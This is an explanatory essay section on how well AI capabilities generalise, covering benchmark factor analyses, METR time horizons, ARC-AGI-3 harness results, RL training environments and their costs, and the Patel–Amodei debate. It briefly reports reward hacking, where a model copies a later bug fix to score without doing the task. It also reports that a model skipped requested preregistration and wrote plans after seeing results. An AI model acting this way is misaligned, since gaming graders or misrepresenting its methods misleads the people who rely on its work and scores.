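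The percentages come from slightly different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Epoch AI's lower figure probably reflects its more varied tests.

In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores, and the average correlation between two mental tests is 0.45 to 0.50. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the average correlation was 0.73. Part of the difference is because many AI benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck affects the scores less. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average fell to 0.63. They also had no tests of spatial ability, and including some might have lowered the average further.

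Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount of general capability. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variance. The researchers could also use these components to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, from models weaker than GPT-3.5 alone.

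Epoch AI's second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and the five lowest-scoring all came from OpenAI.

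Because one factor explains so much, Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out which tests are harder by comparing the results of models that were given several of the same tests, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on the hard ones. Researchers can therefore compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no tests in common.

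However, differences in release date inflate all these figures. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, which produces high correlations whatever the cause of the improvement. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed this trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the common factor remained.

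Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months, but each group contained only seven models. When Krakauer shuffled seven models' scores, which destroys any real relationship, the first component still reached about 58% in one in twenty shuffles. Scores on some benchmarks were also near the maximum by then, leaving less variation to correlate. Krakauer gives 64% for the period after September 2024, but this figure comes from a smaller set of benchmarks and only four models, too few for a test.

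After subtracting the common factor, Krakauer found that the leftover scores had mostly negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces much of the negative correlation. In the invented table, subtract each model's average from its three distances. For A, this leaves −1, 0 and +1. Each model's leftovers must add up to zero, so if one is high, another must be low. The leftovers for any two tests have a correlation of −0.5, although the original scores rise together. With five equally weighted tests, the same arithmetic makes the average correlation about −0.25, very close to Krakauer's −0.24. His data may still contain real clusters, since competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic stayed positively correlated with writing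 short programs.

### Why a common factor does not decide the matter

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. A company with ten times the budget can then buy more practice in every skill, which raises all its scores. Scores on different tasks are therefore highly correlated, even if training in one skill doesn't improve any other.

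Even the strong reading is therefore compatible with a large common factor. The evidence against that reading comes from experiments that changed the training and measured the effect on other skills, such as running RL on mathematics and then testing programming, rather than from tables of finished models' scores.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had invested less. Ruan's results are harder to explain this way, because the models had no fine-tuning or RL aimed at particular skills. But developers also choose pretraining data, which covers the subjects of most standard benchmarks.

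A third possibility lies between these two. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that test scores can correlate without any general ability if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. For example, a tax question and a physics question both require reading and arithmetic, so training on one helps with the other, but only through those shared abilities. This fits the weak reading well, since an AI system starting a new job would already have learned many of the abilities it needs, but not all.

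Common factors also describe how well models perform and give little information about how efficiently they learn. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement (knowledge and skills already acquired). Two models could get identical scores on all 12 tests even if one needed a hundred times as much practice as the other to learn a new job.

Finally, Ben Garfinkel warned in his comments on Ngo's draft that a factor describing differences among people or among models may not be useful for comparing people with models. Suppose we add a test of repairing taps to the invented table, and models A to E score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while most people score 90. The new scores correlate at about 0.9 with the models' average distance, so the test fits the common factor very well, even though all five models are far worse at it than most people. To find such gaps, we have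 to compare models with people on each task.

### How uneven models are compared with people

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a comparison of this kind across several areas. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate comes from fitting a curve:

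P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 100 minutes and METR's typical β of about 0.6, a model completes 77% of 25-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives these estimates for the best models of early 2025:

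| Area | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | measured differently | about 20 months |

Computer use shows that skills can improve together and still be very uneven. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling. If both areas keep improving at the same rate, successive models' scores in the two areas will correlate almost perfectly, but computer use will stay two years behind. Self-driving falls further behind, because its measure grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year, compared with 8 for a horizon that doubles every four months.

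These estimates are rough, particularly for computer use, where METR often had only a model's overall score and had to assume a value for β. One missing component can also hold back a whole area, and fixing it might take much less training than the size of the gap suggests. For example, the paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of the failures examined.

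The comparison is now more than a year old and leaves out most kinds of work. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. Its current tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes AI capabilities as jagged, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

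A much smaller experiment shows how odd the gaps can be. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards it had not seen before, but it failed on a board one move from the solution. When given a finished board, it kept playing until it made an illegal move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

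Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data contained hardly any easy puzzles. A person who can solve a hard board can solve an easy one, because every solution passes through easy positions. The model had seen those positions too, but almost always at the end of long solutions rather than as starting boards. We can't use a model trained on only one puzzle to estimate how large the gaps are in broadly trained models, but it does show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

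### Trials of a recent model

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, described his trials of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on his blog, One Useful Thing. He asked whether the model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He answered "almost" and called the result "Jagged AGI".

One task was to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. This looks like the quick learning that the general-training view predicts, since the device was probably new to the model. But developers train models heavily to read and write code, so most of the task consisted of familiar skills.

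Mollick also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. Fable read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had submitted it, but he stopped before the business started, so the trial didn't test whether Fable could run it.

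The clearest failures concerned taste and judgement. Mollick wanted an enjoyable website based on a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first version was accurate but dull, with fifteen weeks of material and tests. After he complained, it made a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it gave confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poem. Fable could correct each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

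A research project had a similar weakness. Fable found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. The paper made a better first impression on Mollick than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also failed to preregister the study as Mollick had asked, and wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

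These observations come from one expert, Mollick, who chose the tasks, judged the results himself and didn't give the same tasks to people. He admits it is sometimes hard to tell whether a disappointing result comes from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or a vague request. Still, his account suggests that the main weakness of the best models has shifted from simple errors and invented facts to failing to notice when correct work is dull or far too long.

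### A test with unfamiliar games

Developers may have trained for many of the tasks above, so a better test is a held-out task, one they left out of targeted training. The strong reading predicts that performance on it stays near its starting level, however much models improve elsewhere. The weak reading predicts some improvement, but not to human level without far more practice than a person needs. The general-training view predicts that the practice needed to reach human level falls to about the amount a person needs.

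The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds benchmarks around unfamiliar problems, designed ARC-AGI-3 to come close to such a test. It is a collection of interactive games. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize takes its official scores from unpublished games.

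When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models could do almost nothing. In ARC Prize's revised results from April, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

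Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off. That is 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported a large effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

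Several news reports greatly exaggerated the progress from Sol to Astra by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The better figure for measuring progress is 62.7%. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move either, and ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions no hints about the games.

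Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it usually needed no more practice than people did. This is close to the direct comparison with people that the earlier experiments lacked. However, Astra's learning required expensive compute, with the official runs costing about $26,000 under the Standard harness and $19,000 under the Provider Adapter.

### Could developers have prepared for the games?

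ARC-AGI-3 was a much better held-out test in March than in September. Once ARC Prize released it, developers knew what kind of game to expect. They could build thousands of similar games and score each attempt automatically, which makes the games well suited to reinforcement learning. METR warns that benchmark tasks in general are cheap to run and score, so it is easy to improve on them this way. OpenAI clearly paid attention to ARC-AGI-3, since it studied which settings would raise its score on the benchmark.

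The speed of the rise is not good evidence of targeted practice, because general training can produce a similar jump. A game can require several abilities at once, such as remembering what happened, guessing a rule and planning ahead. A model that lacks one of them scores close to zero, and its score can jump when general training supplies the missing ability.

Memorising answers is a less likely explanation, because the scored games are not public. ARC Prize, which ran the tests, observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track them. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the model "a meaningful step change" and says it also learns new environments more efficiently, though OpenAI chose this quotation for its own GPT-6 Astra launch page.

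If OpenAI did no targeted preparation, the result is strong evidence for the general-training view, at least for short games. If it trained Astra on many similar games, learning an unfamiliar game was itself a targeted skill, and a supporter of the weak reading could fairly say that human-level performance came only after practice aimed at it. But that practice would still have been valuable, since it would have let Astra learn each new game about as quickly as a person, without separate training. The strong reading fails in both cases, unless its defenders count every possible game of this kind as a single task.

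Most jobs are also harder to learn than these games, partly because feedback is less immediate. A player finds out within minutes whether a level is complete, but Fable got no sign that its literature course was boring until Mollick said so. To test whether Astra's kind of learning extends to ordinary work, researchers could give a person and a model the same unfamiliar job, the same colleagues to ask and several weeks to improve.

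## If models generalise, why do developers still train them on individual skills?

AI developers pay other companies to build practice versions of spreadsheets, travel websites and office chat programs, so that models can practise for the real ones. People don't train this way for every program they might use at work. If broad training let a model learn new skills about as easily as a person does, these purchases would seem a waste of money. Some critics conclude that developers don't expect their models to learn that easily soon, but there are other reasons to buy practice for particular skills.

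### What a training environment contains

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take plus whatever determines what those actions do, such as files or a simulated program. Each task pairs a prompt, which sets a goal, with a grader, which scores the result. In a copy of Excel, for example, the prompt might ask for a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a correct one. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks.

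Some results are harder to grade. A developer that wants its model to make good slides may buy a copy of PowerPoint with a scoring guide written by management consultants and designers, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. For programming, sellers buy companies' old code, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes, and the model has to find each fix itself.

As with GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always completes. Buyers therefore often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one of the people Barber and Denain interviewed suggested dropping a task once the model completes it about 70% of the time. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model that has to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code and copy the engineers' fix. Preventing this takes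 many rounds of checking. One researcher also complained that a lot of copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

### Who builds environments and what they cost

By January 2026, more than 35 companies had emerged to sell environments, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Surge and Mercor, sell them too, and developers build some themselves. Scale AI, another older supplier, said that over half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

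These are typical prices. The first comes from SemiAnalysis and the rest from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the usual price |

Total spending is much less certain. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but it may have spent far less. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, a report by Wing, which invests in environment companies, put Anthropic's yearly spending with coding and computer-use suppliers in the tens of millions of dollars and forecast three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even fivefold growth would keep that spending below $500 million, though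 the figure excludes environments for other fields and those Anthropic builds itself. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell Chinese developers about $500 million worth of data, only part of which is environments.

All of these sums are small next to the cost of compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Each task also uses compute every time a model practises on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much this would soon be:

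64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. This estimate relies on a forecast of how long attempts would be in 2026. It also uses the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens of output, so the developer's own cost is probably lower. Erdil and his colleagues, who founded the environment seller Mechanize, argue that it makes little sense to save money on a task that will use so much compute. By contrast, *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system called AutoEnv, in which AI models write the environments for about $4 each on average. If environments that cheap were good enough, people would have far less work to do for each skill, even if models still needed as much practice.

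Google was willing to pay much more for the ability to build good environments. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth over $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 staff. Google had completed the hiring deal by September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026).

### The argument that developers don't expect models to learn on the job

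The podcaster Patel (2025) criticises this trade in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, developers have no reason to build skills into them beforehand, and that if they won't, AGI is not close. By AGI he means something like a system that can fully automate 95% of knowledge work. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) lists Patel among the investors in Mechanize, so he has a stake in the trade himself.

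Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. She thought AI would struggle with this. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed what makes workers valuable. A biologist can learn how macrophages look on one laboratory's slides by having someone explain it and then improving with practice, so nobody has to build a training programme for that task and another for the next small one.

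Training would probably work, as the researcher said, but Patel is right about the cost. Even 100 tasks at the lowest price in the table would cost $20,000 before compute, for a skill that one laboratory needs. A general model might do better with a few labelled slides in its prompt, but Patel doesn't report that anyone tried this. The example therefore shows why targeted training is too expensive for such work, but it doesn't show that models need that training to do it.

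Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who compares current training with expert systems, a type of program popular in the 1980s. Engineers built these by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. Developers now pay doctors and people with PhDs for examples of their reasoning, and train models to imitate it. Millidge thinks models must still lack an essential part of learning if they need so much of this effort. Covering every skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow.

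He supports this by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says the two have practically the same design, and that Qwen3 performs far better almost entirely because its training data is larger and much closer to what the tests measure. He likens Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth. He suggests measuring how much of the progress comes from data by training both a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, with the same compute.

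Readers of Millidge's essay pointed to work by Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed most of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency to better algorithms and larger scale. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict Millidge, because they measured how well models predict text, and one of them replied that this measure leaves out many improvements that matter when people use the models. Targeted data could still explain much of the rise in test scores.

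Unlike expert systems, language models trained in one domain also improve in others, at least where pretraining has prepared them, as the RL experiments with Qwen models showed. A rule for diagnosing blood infections was useless to a program that looked for minerals, so every new expert system had to be built almost from scratch. Training language models on expert examples may still be expensive, but the cost needn't rise in proportion to the number of skills.

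### Amodei's reply

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei why developers build environments for particular programs if models will soon learn on the fly. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the company wants enough variety in its RL training for the model to generalise. It doesn't aim to teach every possible skill, just as nobody tries to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining.

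Amodei expects RL to begin generalising as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He compares this to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from books, and getting better at predicting that kind of text didn't help much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. When Amodei gave a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

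This is a reasonable explanation of why a developer would buy environments for skills it doesn't especially care about, but it is weaker as evidence that broad RL will generalise. GPT-2 was also much larger than GPT-1, so the precedent doesn't show how much of the improvement came from breadth rather than size. In the experiments on learning Python, size reduced the need for targeted data the most. GPT-2 was still poor at most tasks without fine-tuning. If RL is now where pretraining was in 2019, good performance on untrained tasks may require another large increase in scale.

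Mechanize's founders had made a similar prediction eight months earlier in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) and estimated how much practice it would take. They noted that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. To use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, developers would need roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks. The founders expected models trained on that much varied practice to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Their estimate gives a rough idea of how much training is "broad enough", which makes the general-training view easier to test.

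It also shows why training on a broad range of tasks is expensive. If each task took a person eight hours, 10,000 years of nonstop work would be about 11 million tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. Barnett and colleagues propose making many of the tasks from existing software. The model would get a detailed specification and have to write a program that behaves exactly like the original, so the original could be used to check the answer. They doubt this would be enough to automate all work, because a model trained this way could be an excellent programmer but still a poor manager.

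People in the industry report limited transfer so far. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's environment products, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens "but there are fundamental limitations". He also sees developers' models diverging as each company chooses which activities to emphasise. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics tasks transfers less well to other abilities than training on other kinds of task, and a researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills, as we would expect from Amodei's account. But one of the main growth areas is office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which another founder thinks suits buyers because it is valuable and easy to measure. Companies that sell environments benefit if generalisation is weak, and Anthropic benefits if people believe it is strong, so neither side's impressions can replace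 published experiments.

### From verifiable tasks to the rest

Patel also told Amodei that so much emphasis on verifiable tasks suggests doubt about generalisation, since people also become good at work that can't be checked automatically. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He is almost certain that this will be enough, but he has some doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR and writing a novel. If he is wrong, models will do all the verifiable tasks but only part of the rest.

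Anthropic hasn't published an experiment that isolates this effect, as far as the interview shows. A company could test it by training a model only on tasks with automatic checks, then asking experts to compare its essays, plans and designs with those it produced before training. The comparison would have to leave out anything trained with scoring guides, such as the consultants' guide to good slides, because these guides let a grader score matters of judgement, and improvement that depends on them comes from targeted work.

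Patel still held this view when he later interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel says that data from human experts underlies most of today's progress. Greenblatt expects more transfer between skills than Patel does. In his experience, current models are extremely good at research tasks with fast feedback and fairly good at the rest, including those that depend on taste and intuition. We would expect this pattern if practice on verifiable tasks helped with other tasks, but less than direct practice does.

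### Why models need so much more data than people

Amodei accepts that the amount of data models use is a real puzzle. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. DeepSeek pretrained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference because people also learn from what they see and touch, but people blind from birth learn language and go on to skilled jobs without sight.

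His explanation is that pretraining and RL fall somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does during life, so pretraining isn't comparable to a human childhood. A model starts with random weights, while a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over an enormous number of lives. In-context learning falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, a model should be judged by how quickly it learns once it is finished, and the trillions of tokens used to train it don't count against it any more than millions of years of evolution count against a child.

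That is a fair way to count, and it matches leaving pretraining out of C. But evolution and pretraining pass on different things. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes of data, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. That is too little to hold the contents of a library, so whatever evolution gave people that helps them learn bookkeeping must be mostly a good way of learning. Pretraining supplies a vast amount of content as well as a way of learning. A model could therefore know far more than any person and still learn new things less efficiently. Amodei answered that trained models are very good at learning within a long prompt. Patel replied that if so, he still didn't see why developers needed so many environments.

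### Training a skill once or learning it everywhere

Developers could have a simple reason to buy environments even if their models learned well on the job. Suppose it costs F to train a skill centrally and c for one deployed system to learn it at work. If N deployments need the skill and can't share what they learn, central training is cheaper when

F < N · c

Training a model centrally to use a spreadsheet program might cost $4.7 million, made up of $300,000 for a good copy of the program and 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each, plus $2,400 of compute per task. If each deployment could instead learn the program from $50 worth of a colleague's time, central training would pay for itself at 94,000 deployments. A popular model may have millions of users who want help with spreadsheets. They also want the model to work on the first day, and the developer wants to sell it before a model that learns better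 exists.

Buying spreadsheet environments is therefore compatible with all three positions on the learning cost, and the first half of Patel's dilemma fails for widely shared skills. Patel more or less concedes this, agreeing that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools such as browsers. But he argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to a company and its circumstances, and that even one person's work changes from day to day. A skill such as identifying macrophages on one laboratory's slides has an N of one, so training it centrally is rarely worthwhile.

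Jobs probably vary a great deal in how much local knowledge they require. Our bookkeeper could use double-entry accounting at any firm, but knowing that the finance director approves strange payments orally helps only at this one. Patel goes too far when he says that no fixed set of skills could automate even a single job, because some jobs consist largely of routine questions with written answers. But his point holds for work in which people spend years getting to know particular clients, machines or colleagues. A developer can't prepare a model for that by buying more copies of common software.

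Central training and learning on the job could also merge. Patel describes Millidge's suggestion that agents could do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which would combine it. Only one agent would have to learn each skill. This would work best for lessons that other firms could use and that the firm where the agent learned them was willing to share. Patel expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would discover much more than the next thousand.

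### When practice needs a simulation

Even where a skill is common enough to justify central training, developers may not be able to simulate it. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) bases his argument on what robotics engineers call the sim-to-real gap. A skill that works in simulation fails in the world because the simulation got some detail wrong.

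The company Figure used reinforcement learning to train a virtual robot to walk, collecting what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours. The real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering is much harder to learn this way. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned only by trial and error held the hammer awkwardly. A robotics executive explained the difference by saying "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer shifts in the hand, so the simulation has to get many forces right, and a small error can leave the robot with a technique that fails with a real hammer. Ropes, balloons and half-full wine glasses are harder still.

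Lee thinks the same difference explains much of the unevenness of language models. A program behaves the same way in training as it does anywhere else, and software can check a mathematical proof line by line, so skills learned in training also work in real use. Most office jobs involve other people, whom nobody knows how to simulate well. Another model can play a customer in training, but a model that learns to satisfy that customer may not satisfy a real one. The alternatives are to pay people to produce examples or to let an imperfect system improve on the job, and Lee considers both much slower and more expensive.

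This is a good argument against building a training environment for every job. It is weaker if skills transfer, because a model can learn to check its work or ask for missing information even in a simulation that gets details wrong. Robotics engineers often vary the friction and weights in a simulation so that the robot learns a technique that works across all of them, and developers could vary their simulated customers in the same way.

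The need for a simulation also depends on how much practice the system requires. People learn to hammer with real nails and spoil only a few. Patel observes that people also need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control. The robots' bodies are therefore good enough for many tasks, but they lack a system that can learn to control them from a realistic amount of experience. A system that needed 200 hours of bookkeeping practice could get it at the firm itself, while one that needed 20,000 hours would almost have to practise in a simulation. If C fell close to Cₕ, a poor simulation would matter much less.

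### Learning from the work itself

Paraphrasing Richard Sutton, Patel told Amodei that the need for special environments is a sign that developers are scaling the wrong method, though he admitted Sutton might put it differently. On this view, a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. It would learn by using them and keep learning from later experience. Continual learning would then be the main method of training rather than something added to a finished model.

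Amodei considers his view essentially the same as that of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", since both expect general methods with a lot of compute to work best. But he and Sutton disagree about whether training on a copy of PowerPoint with a consultant's scoring guide gives a general method more data or builds in human knowledge. If Amodei is right, a developer should be able to leave out the PowerPoint environment, keep thousands of others, and lose little performance, whereas on Sutton's view, as Patel paraphrases it, models would keep needing new environments for new programs.

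Sutton's argument doesn't show that continual learning requires a completely new kind of system. One reader replied to Patel's essay by suggesting that enough varied RL could produce agents that work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation and keep notes for themselves in files. An October 2026 experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) comes close to testing this.

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The instructions encouraged curiosity but assigned no task. The model's weights stayed fixed, and every hour for 30 hours the researchers restored each island and cleared each agent's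 context, so an agent kept only the notes and programs it had saved.

The researchers then gave each agent four goals, with an hour for each, and gave the same goals to 13 fresh copies with empty notes.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Move objects to the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 |
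| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build one tall tower | about the same | about the same |

To check that the notes caused the improvement, Cloos and colleagues edited them. The island starts with enough blocks for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more blocks. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores stayed the same. Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the simulator's designers hadn't known was possible. Without its notes on this technique, one agent needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point.

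Notes could also do harm. One agent wrote that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and its towers became taller when the researchers deleted the note. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never climbed one during its 30 hours or in the tests. Agents rarely deleted anything they had written. A bookkeeping system that recorded a mistaken approval rule in its first week might follow it for months unless someone noticed.

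The tests took place on the same island where the agents had spent 30 hours, so the experiment doesn't show that they would learn a second island any faster. It also had no human participants, and 30 hours is a long time to spend with fourteen objects. But using the same island suits Patel's argument about local skills, because an employee also returns to the same firm. The agents learned facts about one place that no developer had trained them on, and nobody set them tasks or scored their attempts. Learning a firm is harder, partly because the island reset every hour and let the agents repeat any experiment, while a bookkeeper who pays the wrong supplier can't reset the day and try again.

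## What timelines follow from each reading?

People who think AI needs separate training for every skill usually expect broad human-like AI to take a long time, while those who think it can emerge from general training expect it soon. But neither view is enough to estimate a date without further assumptions about how many tasks remain, how fast developers can expand training, and how quickly the work changes.

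### Counting tasks

Suppose developers still have N tasks to train for and start at a rate of r tasks a year. If that rate grows continuously at g, they will have trained r · (e^(gt) − 1)/g tasks after t years. Setting this equal to N gives the time they need:

T = ln(1 + gN/r) / g

Without growth, T is N/r. If new tasks also appear at a rate of a per year and r stays constant, T is N/(r − a). The examples below use invented numbers, all with a starting rate of 500 tasks a year. If the rate doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.693.

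| Tasks left to train | Growth in the rate | New tasks per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | none | none | 40 years |
| 20,000 | doubles yearly | none | about 4.8 years |
| 2,000 | none | none | 4 years |
| 2,000 | doubles yearly | none | about 1.9 years |
| 20,000 | none | 400 | 200 years |
| 20,000 | doubles yearly | 400 | about 5 years |

In the rows with 2,000 tasks, general training already covers 90% of the work. A forecaster who expects that, but no growth in training capacity, predicts 4 years. Another who thinks general training covers none of the work, but expects capacity to double every year, predicts 4.8 years, so the two forecasts are less than a year apart even though the forecasters disagree about how AI learns.

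If capacity stays at 500 tasks a year and 400 new tasks appear each year, the backlog shrinks by only 100 tasks a year. With 500 or more new tasks a year, developers never finish. If capacity doubles every year, though, 400 new tasks a year delay completion by less than two months.

The strong and weak readings differ mainly in how large r is, because the same people can cover more tasks when each one takes less human work to train. The earlier bookkeeping example used invented figures of 20,000 hours of human work per job on the strong reading and 1,000 on the weak one. At those rates, a workforce of 5,000 people, each working 2,000 hours a year, could cover 500 jobs a year on the strong reading and 10,000 on the weak one. On the weak reading, the workforce would finish 20,000 jobs in two years without growing.

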